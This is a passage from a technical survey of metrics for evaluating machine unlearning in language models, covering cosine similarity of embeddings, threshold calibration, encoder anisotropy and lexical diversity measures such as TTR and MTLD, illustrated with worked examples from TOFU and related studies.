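What a cosine similarity score means depends on the text the answer is compared with. Yuan and colleagues compare the unlearned model's answer with its answer before unlearning, so their score measures how much the answer changed, regardless of whether the earlier one was right. If the original model credited *The Origin of Species* to Wallace and the unlearned model gives the same answer, the score is 1, although the model never had the correct answer to leak.

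Comparing the model's answer with the true answer measures leakage more directly, but it also makes the score depend on how the reference is written. In the test on real people, one reference answer states only that the film director Dario Argento is Italian, while Llama 3's answer to the same question added his professions, birth date and birthplace. Both are correct, but the added details make the embeddings less similar. Comparing with the model's own answer from before unlearning avoids most of this problem, because both texts come from models that tend to answer in similar ways.

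In *GRACE*, Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) cite Yuan and colleagues for their cosine measure, but they compare the output with the true answer rather than with the original model's answer. They also use it for a different purpose, applying it only to held-out questions that test whether the model's other abilities survived. They score forgetting with ROUGE and the probability of the true answer. The choice of comparison text makes little difference on TOFU, because the model before unlearning has learned to reproduce the true answers almost exactly. It can make a large difference for a skill or an exam subject in which the original model made many mistakes.

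The third possible reference is a retrained model's answer, which shows how close the unlearned model is to the ideal result. A low similarity score does not necessarily mean that unlearning failed, because two models that know nothing about an invented author's parents may make up different occupations for them. The evaluator therefore needs to measure how similar the answers of two separately retrained models are to each other, and then check whether the unlearned model's similarity to a retrained model falls in the same range. Alternatively, the evaluator can measure how similar the retrained and unlearned models' answers each are to the true answers, and compare the two averages.

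### Why the target is not zero

A high score is good on the retain set, because unlearning should leave those answers unchanged. On the forget set, it suggests that the model still answers as it did before unlearning, or still says something close to the truth. As with accuracy, the ideal score on the forget set is that of a retrained model, which need not be zero. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless reward a score of zero, because their summary measure of forgetting subtracts the average of five scores, including the cosine, from 1.

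A model with no knowledge of the forget set would still score above zero on ROUGE. In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned only on the TOFU authors outside the forget set, and its answers about the authors it had never seen had an average ROUGE of 0.4082 against the true answers. One question is about the occupations of an invented writer's parents. The true answer is that the father was a civil engineer and the mother was unemployed, but the model wrote that they were a make-up artist and a research scientist. The two answers still share words because both repeat the writer's name and mention a father and a mother, as the question requires, and because the model had learned the usual style of answer from the other authors.

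*R-TOFU* gives a second baseline. A reasoning model scored a ROUGE of 0.4036 on the forget set before any training on the invented authors and 0.7424 afterwards, so more than half of the later score was there before the model had learned a single fact. An evaluator can subtract the baseline:

share of learned similarity left = (unlearned − baseline) / (original − baseline).

With these figures, an unlearned model that scored 0.50 would have kept about 28 per cent of the similarity that training added. The ideal baseline is a retrained model. The baseline in *R-TOFU* had not been trained on the other authors either, so it had not learned the style of the answers. A retrained model might therefore score somewhat higher.

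Yuan and colleagues know that their target differs from a retrained model. When they asked GPT-4o to judge the answers of the model that had never seen the forget set, it classed 74 per cent of them as hallucinations, plausible statements that are false. They argue that a person who has asked for deletion may not want a model inventing facts about them, and that it would be better for the model to produce nothing relevant or to admit ignorance. Although this aim differs from matching a retrained model, it is reasonable for a product, and a score near zero is the right target for it.

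The values 0.4082 and 0.4036 are ROUGE scores, and no formula converts them into cosine similarities. A cosine baseline requires running the same encoder on the retrained model's answers.

### Evidence that the measure finds something

The main argument for embeddings is that a model can stop copying a text and still convey its content. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on news articles, applying four unlearning methods and several other interventions, and giving the model the openings of 1,000 articles to continue. They compared each continuation with the original article on eight measures. Seven compared the wording, and the eighth was the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Unlearning reduced the overlap on most measures, but every method still left some continuations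 with a high cosine similarity to the original. Wei and colleagues concluded that similarity of meaning is harder to reduce than copying.

A count of matching words is not enough to show whether a text has really changed. MemFree, for example, is a filter that blocks any run of words found in a protected text as the model writes. In a test where the model was given the article, the filter led it to drop spaces, misspell words and change "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" to "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season". The matching passages became shorter, but the text remained almost the same.

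High similarity in this study is weaker evidence of leftover knowledge than it may seem, because the opening of an article reveals its subject, and a model that had never seen the rest might also write something similar in meaning. The unlearned models lost about 30 to 60 per cent of their score on factual questions about the news, yet their embedding similarity stayed high, so it probably reflects the topic in large part.

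In later work the average fell much further. Yuan and colleagues trained the model towards equal probabilities for every token, which brought the average cosine on the forget set down to about 0.1 on TOFU and 0.09 in their test on real people, but the model then answered with strings of meaningless characters. Teaching the model to refuse also brought the average below 0.1. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a variant of gradient ascent whose steps shrink as the true answer becomes less probable, left it at 0.77 on the smallest TOFU task and 0.58 on the real people. Similarity of meaning is therefore much harder to remove when the model goes on writing normal answers about the subject than when it may refuse or write nonsense.

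*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) seems to provide stronger support. They made a model unlearn the full names of invented TOFU authors, briefly retrained it on other material, and checked whether the names came back. They used three scores: whether the exact name appeared in the answer, the answer's cosine similarity to the one from before unlearning, and GPT-4o's judgment of whether the name had returned. The correlations between the three scores ranged from 0.992 to 0.997, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

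Those correlations rest on the averages from eight conditions:

| Retraining material | Steps | Name appears | Cosine | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the same authors | 11 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| | 23 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| | 35 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 0.0 |
| | 47 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 0.0 |
| Names of different authors, in the same sentence form | 11 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| | 23 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.9 |
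| | 35 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| | 47 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.9 |

Four conditions score at the bottom of every scale and three score near the top, so almost any sensible measure would correlate strongly with the others. But the measures rank the top three differently. The name appears most often after 23 steps, GPT-4o gives its highest score after 35, and cosine similarity peaks after 47.

The data also don't include the hardest case, an answer that keeps the old sentence but puts a different name in it. Such an answer would have scored far higher than the answers without the name, whose average cosines of 0.01 to 0.03 mean that they hardly resembled the old ones. The study is good evidence that the cosine can distinguish a restored answer from one that has disappeared, but it doesn't test whether the cosine can distinguish a right name from a wrong one.

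### The same sentence with a different fact

A simplified calculation shows why a wrong name can leave the cosine high. Suppose each word in an answer added an independent direction to the embedding, with equal weight. If k of n words changed, the cosine would be (n − k)/n. The TOFU answer giving the full name of an author born in Kuwait City repeats the place and date of birth from the question, so only three of its 22 words are the name. Replacing those three would give a cosine of 19/22, or 0.86. If the answer were the name alone, replacing it would reduce the cosine to zero. Real encoders adjust each word to its context and can give names more weight than "the" or "of", so the actual figures will differ, but the repeated words still dilute the effect of a wrong name.

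Yuan and colleagues' results on their smallest task, 40 questions about two invented authors, fit this account. The last column comes from a separate model that checks whether the true answer follows from the unlearned model's answer.

| Unlearning method | Cosine with earlier answer | ROUGE with true answer | Probability of true answer | Share of answers that still imply the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
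| Gradient ascent | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 30% |
| NPO | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 28% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0% |
| Refusals | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0% |

All four methods also included ordinary training on the retain set. After gradient ascent, the answers still had high cosine similarity to the old ones, but 70 per cent of them no longer implied the truth. One answer from the NPO model gave the right birthplace and birth date for the author from Kuwait City, but gave the name as Fatima Al-Sabah instead of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. An evaluator who relied on cosine similarity would call this a failure to forget, although the model no longer gave the author's name.

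On the retain set, the same weakness has the opposite effect, making a model's knowledge look better preserved than it is. The NPO model's answers had an average cosine of 0.92, which looks like almost perfect preservation, but only 34 per cent of them contained nothing beyond what the true answer supports. With the equal-probabilities method, the average cosine was slightly lower, at 0.91, but the share was 63 per cent. Choosing between the two methods by cosine would therefore favour NPO, even though more of its answers contained unsupported content.

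Numbers and negation raise the same difficulty. "Darwin wrote the book in 1859" and "Darwin wrote the book in 1895" share their topic, grammar and nearly all their words. "Darwin did not write the book" differs from its opposite by a couple of short, common words. How an encoder handles these differences depends partly on its training. Sentence-BERT and the supervised version of SimCSE train on labelled contradictions, which provide some training signal for separating a statement from its denial. The unsupervised version of SimCSE has no such examples, and its loss does not treat a change of date as more important than a change of style.

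### Added text, refusals and missing frames

Invented additions, by contrast, lower the cosine similarity, because the embedding covers the whole text. The model that said Grimkov had written five novels went on to list made-up titles, repeating two of them. ROUGE-L recall ignores such additions because it measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer. Yuan and colleagues included cosine similarity partly to catch them. A lower score could come from the invented titles, the wrong number or a correct answer with more detail than before, and the score alone cannot be used to tell which.

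Refusals produce the most misleading scores. In the table above, the model that had learned to refuse has the lowest cosine of the four, so it appears to have forgotten the most. But it still gives the words of the true answer an average probability of 0.72, against 0.09 after gradient ascent. Refusal training changed how the model begins its reply but did little to remove its knowledge of the answer. A refusal can also score high without leaking anything, if the original model already declined to answer the question and the unlearned model declines in similar words.

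An answer can also move far from the old one because the model has lost the wording around a fact but still knows the fact. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* divides each answer into the frame, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. As unlearning continued, the loss on the frame rose faster than the loss on the name, because the frame recurs across the forget set. When the researchers supplied the frame as the start of the answer, the model completed it with the correct name in about 90 per cent of cases, including at stages where it had largely stopped giving the name when asked only the question. The frame makes up most of such an answer, so losing it sharply lowers the cosine similarity even if the model still knows the name.

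*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adopts the measures of Yuan and colleagues but uses cosine similarity only in its score for preserved ability, not in its score for forgetting. This suits the paper's aim of producing a model that answers questions about the forget set in normal sentences but without the facts. Such answers would resemble the old ones in subject and form, so the forgetting score should not reward low similarity.

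Before using an encoder on the forget set, an evaluator can test it on the original model's answers. For each answer, the evaluator writes one faithful paraphrase and several altered versions, each with one name or number changed or a "not" added. If the paraphrases consistently score as more similar to the original answers than the altered versions do, the encoder can detect those changes in answers of that length and style. If the two groups' scores overlap, no threshold will separate them.

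## Choosing a similarity threshold

Cosine similarity is a continuous scale, so deciding whether an answer has changed requires a threshold, and researchers choose different ones. Jiang and colleagues use 0.8 when they compare answers after Learning With Forgetting with answers after fine-tuning alone. They write that a score above 80 per cent is "typically required" to call two sentences similar with confidence, but they cite no source. Most of their scores fall below 0.8, and they conclude that unlearning substantially changed the meaning of the answers in most combinations of tasks.

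### Where the usual numbers come from

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, use 0.7. They collect the 50 tokens that a model ranks highest for a subject and accept a token if its cosine with any plausible word from Wikipedia reaches the cut-off. To support the choice, they list 17 pairs of words scored with the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Those nearest the cut-off are the most informative:

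| Pair | Cosine | Accepted at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|
| task, project | 0.56 | no |
| publicity, advertising | 0.62 | no |
| student, school | 0.65 | no |
| movie, cinema | 0.68 | no |
| combat, fight | 0.71 | yes |
| computer, laptop | 0.71 | yes |
| art, painting | 0.72 | yes |

With a cut-off of 0.7, "computer" and "laptop" count as similar but "movie" and "cinema" do not. Moving the cut-off would not solve the problem, because "student" and "school", which mean different things, score higher than "publicity" and "advertising", which are nearly synonyms. Choe and colleagues describe 0.7 as a conservative choice, and it may be good enough for their purpose. But they chose it for single words, so it can't be used to decide what two paragraphs of reasoning should score.

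*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* accepts an answer that does not match the reference exactly if their similarity is at least 0.7, and it uses a threshold of 0.8 to check whether the forget and retain questions overlap. For each paper in the forget set, the check takes the highest cosine similarity between any of its questions and any question from the retain papers, excluding the one retain paper paired with it. These maximum scores are mostly between 0.45 and 0.65, with a mean of about 0.53, and none reaches 0.8. This suggests little overlap, but the strength of the evidence depends on how high the same encoder scores two questions about the same claim. The study's two forget sets ask about the same claims in different words, so comparing their questions could provide that score.

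Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) use a much lower cut-off of 0.5 in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, but it applies to keyword vectors and has no bearing on sentence embeddings. They identify the words in a prompt that most influence the answer, before and after unlearning, and record each set as a list of ones and zeros. If the words were "Harry" and "Potter" before and only "Harry" after, the vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 0), and their cosine is 1/√2, or 0.71. The score measures keyword overlap and involves no encoder. They chose 0.5 by trying a range of values.

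### A good encoder can have any cut-off

Researchers usually validate an encoder by comparing its cosines with similarity ratings from people. They report the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the pairs. Replacing every cosine s with (s + 3)/4 would leave the order and the correlation unchanged, but every pair that originally scored at least 0.2 would now pass a cut-off of 0.8.

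Real encoders differ almost this much. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, ran six common encoders on the same 1,379 sentence pairs, which people had rated for similarity. When rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the human ratings were at least 0.8 for 24.5 per cent of the pairs. The last column shows how many of the pairs scored at 0.8 or above by an encoder also had a human rating of at least 0.8.

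| Encoder | Correlation with human ratings | Pairs with a cosine of 0.8 or more | Share of those that people also rated 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% |

e5-base ranks the pairs best but is almost the worst encoder to use with a cut-off of 0.8. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. Switching encoders could therefore change an evaluator's conclusion from "most answers changed" to "most answers stayed the same". SimCSE, which Jiang and colleagues used, was not among the six encoders, so these results do not show whether 0.8 is strict or lenient for it.

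Tacheny cites *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) for the warning that a threshold learned for one model may not suit another. Even with a single encoder, one threshold may not suit every question. Tacheny also describes work on semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. The developers found that no single fixed threshold guarantees a correct answer, so they learn a separate threshold for each stored prompt. Jiang and colleagues' five tasks range from arithmetic to film reviews, which is a good reason to calibrate the threshold separately for each task.

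### Why unrelated texts can score high

Many encoders produce embeddings concentrated in a small part of the space, a property called anisotropy. Two unrelated texts can therefore have a cosine well above zero, whereas it would be near zero if embeddings pointed evenly in all directions. Kawin Ethayarajh showed in 2019 that the internal representations of BERT and GPT-2 are anisotropic, increasingly so in the upper layers.

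A simple case shows the effect on the scores. Suppose that every vector has a part of length 2 that is the same for all texts, and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. If the individual parts of two texts have a cosine of c, the cosine of the whole vectors is

(4 + c) / 5.

Two unrelated texts (c = 0) score 0.8, and two texts whose individual parts are halfway between unrelated and identical (c = 0.5) score 0.9. The encoder still ranks the pairs correctly, but a cut-off of 0.8 accepts almost every pair.

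In more severe cases the ranking suffers too. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 encoders on seven datasets. GPT-2, used as an encoder without further training, was the extreme case. One of its 768 coordinates held 41 per cent of the variance, and pairs of random sentences had an average cosine of 0.996. With any of the usual cut-offs, nearly any two answers would count as unchanged.

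Parupudi classed nine of the encoders as crowded because one coordinate held more than 1 per cent of the variance. Most were ordinary language models not trained to compare sentences. The average correlation between cosine and the correct labels was 0.324 on these nine, against 0.602 on the other ten. Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised the crowded encoders' average to 0.417. It also eliminated 87 per cent of the advantage that other similarity measures had over cosine, while removing ten random directions eliminated only about 10 per cent. This is good evidence that a few dominant directions cause much of cosine's poor performance on crowded encoders, although removing them also removes any other information they carry.

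Encoders trained to compare sentences, such as SimCSE, usually avoid this ranking failure, but their scores can still all be high. Parupudi's well-spread group includes E5-large, yet e5-base, from the same family, gave 82.6 per cent of Tacheny's pairs a score of at least 0.8. Checking the spread of the variance therefore helps in choosing an encoder, but it does not provide a threshold.

The texts themselves can also raise the scores. Answers to different dentistry questions share a subject and a vocabulary, and if the prompt's worked examples all end with "The answer is", the answers share a template too. Long texts that share most of their words can score high even when one contradicts the other. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example using the sentence encoder SONAR. Two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one saying that funding "may" be available and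 the other that it "may very well" be, have a cosine of 0.96. With one of them negated, the cosine is 0.98, so no threshold can accept the harmless rewording and reject the negation.

### Whether the cosine itself is arbitrary

A more basic objection is that the cosine may not measure similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models of the kind used to recommend films. Such a model learns a vector for each user and each film, and predicts a user's interest from the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Doubling one coordinate in every user vector and halving the same coordinate in every film vector changes the cosines between films but leaves all the predictions the same.

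For example, the film vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Halving the second coordinate gives (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), with a cosine of 0.6. Dividing it by ten instead gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98. The three versions make identical predictions, so nothing in the training data favors one cosine over the others.

Steck and colleagues proved this for one method of training linear models. Another common method penalises large values in the user and film vectors separately, and the cosines it produces are unique. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar problems or worse, but they did not test any. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the proof and attributes the problem to training on dot products and then comparing cosines. When all vectors must have length 1, the coordinates can no longer be rescaled freely.

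Bouhsine's reply largely answers the objection for encoders like SimCSE, whose training loss uses the cosine directly, but the scores still have no absolute scale.

### Calibrating a cut-off

Tacheny's way of supplying the scale is to fit an increasing function that converts each encoder's cosine s into an estimate of the human rating. The simplest of the three functions he tried is

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

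where a and b are fitted on several thousand rated pairs. Because the function always increases, it keeps the order of the pairs. On new pairs from the same benchmark, between about 79 and 86 per cent of those with a converted score of at least 0.8 were ones that people had also rated that high, whichever encoder or function he used.

The converted scores did not carry over to two other datasets, whose raters had judged how related the sentences were. On one of them, the average gap between all-mpnet's scores and the human ratings grew from 0.041 before conversion to about 0.11 after it. An evaluator who borrows a conversion from a public benchmark may therefore do worse than with the raw cosine. It is safer to calibrate on answers of the kind that the test will compare:

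1. Collect pairs known to agree. These can be answers with faithful paraphrases, or answers to the same question from two training runs without unlearning.
2. Collect pairs known to differ, such as answers to different questions in the same format.
3. Score both groups with the encoder and settings that the evaluation will use, and plot the two distributions on one axis.
4. Choose the cut-off according to the cost of each kind of error.
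5. Check it on pairs from the real comparison that people have labelled by hand.

Answers from two training runs can differ on a fact, so someone should read them before treating them as matches. Paraphrases show how high two texts with the same meaning score, while scores between repeated runs also reflect ordinary variation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator scores 200 pairs of each kind. For an answer in the forget set, the worse error is to call it changed when it still has its old meaning, because that hides a failure to forget. On the retain set, the worse error is to call an answer unchanged when it has changed, because that hides damage. If the worse error costs five times as much as the other, and the evaluator expects about half the answers to have changed, the relative costs are:

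| Cut-off | Matching pairs below it | Differing pairs at or above it | Cost on the forget set | Cost on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1% | 35% | 40 | 176 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 12% | 27 | 63 |
| 0.75 | 6% | 5% | 35 | 31 |
| 0.80 | 15% | 2% | 77 | 25 |
| 0.90 | 45% | 0% | 225 | 45 |

At 0.70, for example, the weighted error on the forget set is 5 × 3 + 12 = 27. The best cut-off in the table is 0.70 for the forget set and 0.80 for the retain set, even though the encoder and the type of answer are the same. If both kinds of error had equal weight, 0.75 would be best. The best cut-off also depends on the expected share of changed answers. An evaluator who expects nearly all forget-set answers to have changed should give more weight to errors on differing pairs, which would raise the cut-off.

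Hartill (2024), in *Teaching Smaller Language Models To Generalise To Unseen Compositional Questions*, wanted to exclude test questions that a model could answer from memory because its training data contained a similar example. He scored each pair of test and training examples by averaging the cosine similarity of their questions and that of their answers, then multiplying by 100. To choose a cut-off, he tried a series of values, read the ten most similar remaining pairs in each test set, and settled on 60, where he found none that looked memorisable. The lowest-scoring pair that did look memorisable was well above 60. This strict cut-off left only 867 of 3,277 questions in one test set, but that loss is acceptable when a single memorised answer could distort the result.

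### Checking the cut-off by hand

The differing pairs in the calibration are easy to tell apart because they answer different questions and so usually concern different things. An unlearned model's wrong answer is harder to distinguish from the old answer because both respond to the same question. To measure how much this matters, the evaluator draws a random sample of pairs from the real comparison and has people label them by hand. The labellers should not see the similarity scores.

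Suppose that they label 100 pairs from the forget set and judge that 40 have the same meaning and 60 do not. With the cut-off at 0.70, the encoder puts 3 of the 40 matching pairs below the line, or 7.5 per cent, and 15 of the 60 differing pairs at or above it, or 25 per cent. The second error rate is about twice the 12 per cent from the calibration. The evaluator can raise the cut-off and accept more errors on matching pairs, or keep it and correct the result:

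corrected share unchanged = (share at or above the cut-off − d) / (1 − m − d),

where m is the error rate on matching pairs and d the error rate on differing pairs. If half of all the answers in the full test reach the cut-off, the corrected share is (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.075 − 0.25), or about 37 per cent. The correction is only as good as the hand-labelled sample. With 3 errors in 40 pairs, the 95 per cent interval for m runs from about 3 to 20 per cent. If m and d together come close to 1, the cut-off hardly separates the two groups and the correction becomes useless.

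### Counting answers instead of averaging them

A threshold calibrated on pairs of answers applies to each pair separately. Jiang and colleagues instead compare 0.8 with a single similarity for each combination of tasks, apparently an average over the questions. That average can be below 0.8 even if most of the answers score above it.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 answers have a cosine of 0.95 with the old ones and the other 40 have a cosine of 0.35. The average is

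(60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.35) / 100 = 0.71.

An average similarity below a threshold of 0.8 can suggest that the model's answers changed, even if most of them are almost the same as before. The average can also miss changes. If 75 answers score 0.97 and 25 score 0.35, the average is about 0.82, which suggests that the answers stayed the same even though a quarter of them changed.

The share of answers at or above the cut-off describes both cases correctly, as 60 and 75 per cent. The share needs an interval, because a different set of questions would give a different result. For 60 out of 100, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 50 to 69 per cent, which only just supports the claim that most answers stayed the same. If several questions concern the same person or document, their answers tend to change together, which makes the interval wider. The evaluator can then estimate it by repeatedly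 drawing whole groups of questions at random and recalculating the share. The interval still doesn't account for variation between training runs.

The share also needs a baseline. If two training runs without unlearning agree on only 85 of the 100 answers at the same cut-off, then the 60 per cent after unlearning is a fall of 25 points, not 40. An average similarity can also be useful if the evaluator compares it with the average for the two runs rather than with a cut-off meant for single pairs.

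Reporting the share of answers that pass at several neighbouring cut-offs shows how much the result depends on the choice. In the example with 60 answers at 0.95 and 40 at 0.35, every cut-off from 0.4 to 0.9 gives 60 per cent, so choosing 0.7 or 0.8 makes no difference. If the scores cluster around 0.75, that choice could change the finding, and the evaluator should read the answers that score between the two cut-offs.

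## Measuring lexical diversity

An answer with low cosine similarity to the old one could be a sensible sentence on another subject or a single word repeated up to the length limit. Lexical diversity, the variety of words in a text, helps to distinguish these cases. It is also easy to calculate, because it needs neither a reference answer nor an encoder.

### Types, tokens and their ratio

In the study of vocabulary, a token is one occurrence of a word, and a type is a distinct word. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens but only four types, because "the" occurs twice. The type-token ratio (TTR) divides the number of types V by the number of tokens N:

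TTR = V / N,

which is 0.8 here. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026) describes the relationship between these two numbers as the most frequent basis for measuring how rich a vocabulary is.

The type-token ratio comes from research on speech. The American speech pathologist Wendell Johnson described it in 1944. In 1957 Mildred Templin published a study of 480 children aged three to eight, which found a ratio of roughly one half at every age. Older children know more words, so a good measure of vocabulary should have given them higher scores. Brian Richards explained in 1987 that the ratio falls as a speech sample gets longer, and older children say more. He recommended comparing samples with the same number of words.

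Language models' tokens include parts of words, which complicates the count. In one failed run of gradient ascent, Yao and colleagues got an answer consisting of the string "httpsbleacherbleacherin". A program that splits text at spaces counts this as one word, with the maximum TTR of 1. A program that uses the model's own tokens would probably detect the repetition. Evaluators also differ on whether to count punctuation and very common words. *Three Buddhist Vocabularies* (2026), for example, removes common words before calculating TTR, which usually raises the ratio. Any of these choices can work if evaluators treat both models' answers the same way.

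### A correct answer followed by a loop

Yuan and colleagues give an example of damage that a diversity measure can detect. They asked an unlearned model where to find the Eiffel Tower. It wrote a correct eight-word sentence that named Paris, added four more words, including "work", and then repeated "work" eight times. The ROUGE score is still 1, because the true answer is the single word "Paris", which appears in the output.

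The output has 20 tokens and 12 types, so its TTR is 0.60. If the loop had continued to 256 tokens, the number of types would still be 12 and the TTR would be 0.05.

Yuan and colleagues use token entropy instead, which also takes account of how often each word occurs. With f(w) as the share of the tokens that are the word w, the score is

token entropy = −Σ f(w) log₂ f(w) / log₂ N.

It is 1 if every word is different and 0 if the whole text is one repeated word. In the example, "work" makes up 9 of the 20 tokens and each of the other 11 words makes up one. The top of the fraction is

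0.45 × 1.15 + 11 × 0.05 × 4.32 = 2.90,

and log₂ 20 is 4.32, so the token entropy is 0.67. Another text of 20 tokens and 12 types might use eight words twice and four words once. Its TTR would also be 0.60, but its token entropy would be 0.81, because the repetition is spread over several words. Token entropy can therefore distinguish a text that gets stuck on one word from a text that merely reuses its vocabulary.

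The loops were probably much longer than the printed example suggests. Across all the questions about world facts, the same unlearning run had an average ROUGE of 0.41 but an average token entropy of only 0.10. The Eiffel Tower answer would have a token entropy of about 0.05 if its loop ran to 256 tokens.

### Why longer texts score lower

A text soon uses up the common words of its language and then has to repeat them, so the number of tokens grows faster than the number of types. Heaps' law, an approximate rule named after the computer scientist Harold Heaps, describes this growth as

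V = K Nᵇ,

where K and b depend on the language and the kind of text, and b is less than 1. Dividing both sides by N gives

TTR = K Nᵇ⁻¹,

which falls as N grows. With K = 3 and b = 0.7, the TTR is 0.93 at 50 words, 0.75 at 100 and 0.57 at 250, although the style has not changed. The rule does not suit very short texts. With these constants it predicts a ratio above 1 for anything shorter than 39 words, which is impossible.

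This effect can make comparisons between models misleading. Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026), in *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, asked GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write in two West African languages, Hausa and Fongbe. Depending on the task, the average TTR was between 0.81 and 0.96 for Gemini and between 0.46 and 0.71 for GPT-4o Mini. Adjovi and colleagues call Gemini's higher ratio "largely an artifact of output length". Its answers averaged 32 words in Hausa and 18 in Fongbe, compared with 155 and 119 for GPT-4o Mini.

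Gemini's answers follow the same pattern. Its Hausa dialogues averaged 20 words and had a TTR of 0.92. When a prompt asked it to change topic partway through, its answers averaged 73 words and the ratio fell to 0.81. The researchers also looked for repeated sentences and repeated four-word sequences, and found low rates for both models on every task, so GPT-4o Mini's lower ratios were not a sign of loops.

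Unlearning often changes the length of answers. Suppose the original model explains its answers in 250 words and the unlearned model writes only 50. With the constants above, TTR would rise by 62 per cent without any change in style. If unlearning makes the answers longer and more rambling, TTR falls, even if the model never repeats the same text in a loop. Evaluators should therefore report answer length with any TTR.

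### Correcting for length

The simplest remedy, which Richards recommended, is to compare the same number of words from each text. This works well for ordinary prose but can miss a loop, because loops tend to come at the end of an answer. The first 12 words of the Eiffel Tower answer are all different, so an evaluator who kept only those would get a TTR of 1. To include the end of the text, an evaluator can divide each text into segments of equal length and average their ratios, a method that goes back to Johnson.

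**Corrected TTR** divides the number of types by a square root:

corrected TTR = V / √(2N).

Under Heaps' law, corrected TTR equals K Nᵇ⁻⁰·⁵ / √2, which is independent of length only if b is exactly 0.5. With b = 0.7, it rises from 4.6 at 50 words to 6.4 at 250, so it overcorrects for length. For creative writing in the Hausa study, Gemini averaged 24 types in 27 words and GPT-4o Mini 68 types in 104. The uncorrected ratio is higher for Gemini, but corrected TTR is higher for GPT-4o Mini, at about 4.7 compared with 3.3. Neither ranking is reliable when the lengths differ this much.

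In *ChatGPT as a commenter to the news*, Tseng, Verberne and van der Putten (2023) used corrected TTR to compare readers' comments on Dutch news articles with comments by GPT-3.5. They justify the correction by stating that longer texts tend to have higher TTR, but longer texts tend to have lower TTR. Their main finding probably still holds. On the first of their ten articles, the readers' comments scored 14.4 and the most varied set of GPT-3.5 comments scored 9.8. With b = 0.7, length alone would produce that gap only if the readers' text were about seven times as long, and the researchers had asked GPT-3.5 for comments of about the same length.

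The formula for the corrected type-token ratio also varies between publications. *Automatic Identification of Alzheimer's Disease using Lexical Features extracted from Language Samples* (2023) omits the 2 under the square root, which makes every score 41 per cent higher. Corrected scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

**Moving-average TTR** calculates the ratio in a window of w words, moves the window along by one word at a time, and averages the results:

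moving-average TTR = [1 / (N − w + 1)] Σ Vᵢ / w,

where Vᵢ is the number of types in window i. Every window has the same length, so the length of the whole text matters little. The text does have to be at least as long as the window. *Three Buddhist Vocabularies* uses 500 words, which suits scripture but is longer than most answers to test questions. A window of 10 or 20 words would fit more answers. It also helps to report the lowest ratio in any window, because a short loop barely lowers the average of a long text. With a ten-word window, the Eiffel Tower answer has an average of 0.68 but a minimum of 0.30.

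**MTLD**, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is the average number of words that a text can run before its TTR falls to a fixed level, usually 0.72. Philip McCarthy and Scott Jarvis published it in 2010. *Reviews Matter* (2018), which applied it to more than 28 million chapters of fan fiction, describes the counting:

1. The program goes through the text word by word and updates the TTR as it goes.
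2. When the ratio reaches 0.72 or less, the program counts one factor and starts again from the next word.
3. Any words left at the end count as part of a factor. The part is 0 if they are all different and approaches 1 as their ratio approaches 0.72.

*PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that play patients with depression, gives the final formula for MTLD. The program divides N by the number of factors, does the same for a count that runs from the end of the text to the beginning, and averages the two results. For the Eiffel Tower answer, the forward count has two factors and the backward count has four, so MTLD is (20/2 + 20/4) / 2, or 7.5.

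MTLD is unstable for short texts, and *PSI-Bench* applies it only to conversations in which the patient's side has at least 100 tokens. *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) describes an earlier study that supports this minimum, but that study tested speech from only 20 learners of English. MTLD is undefined for an answer with no repeated words, because the number of factors is zero.

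HD-D, a related measure, calculates the probability that each type would appear in a random sample of 42 words from the text, without dividing the text into segments (*Predicting CEFRL levels in learner English*, 2018). Answers shorter than 42 words are again too short to measure this way.

**Distinct-n** counts sequences of n words instead of single words:

distinct-n = different n-word sequences / all n-word sequences.

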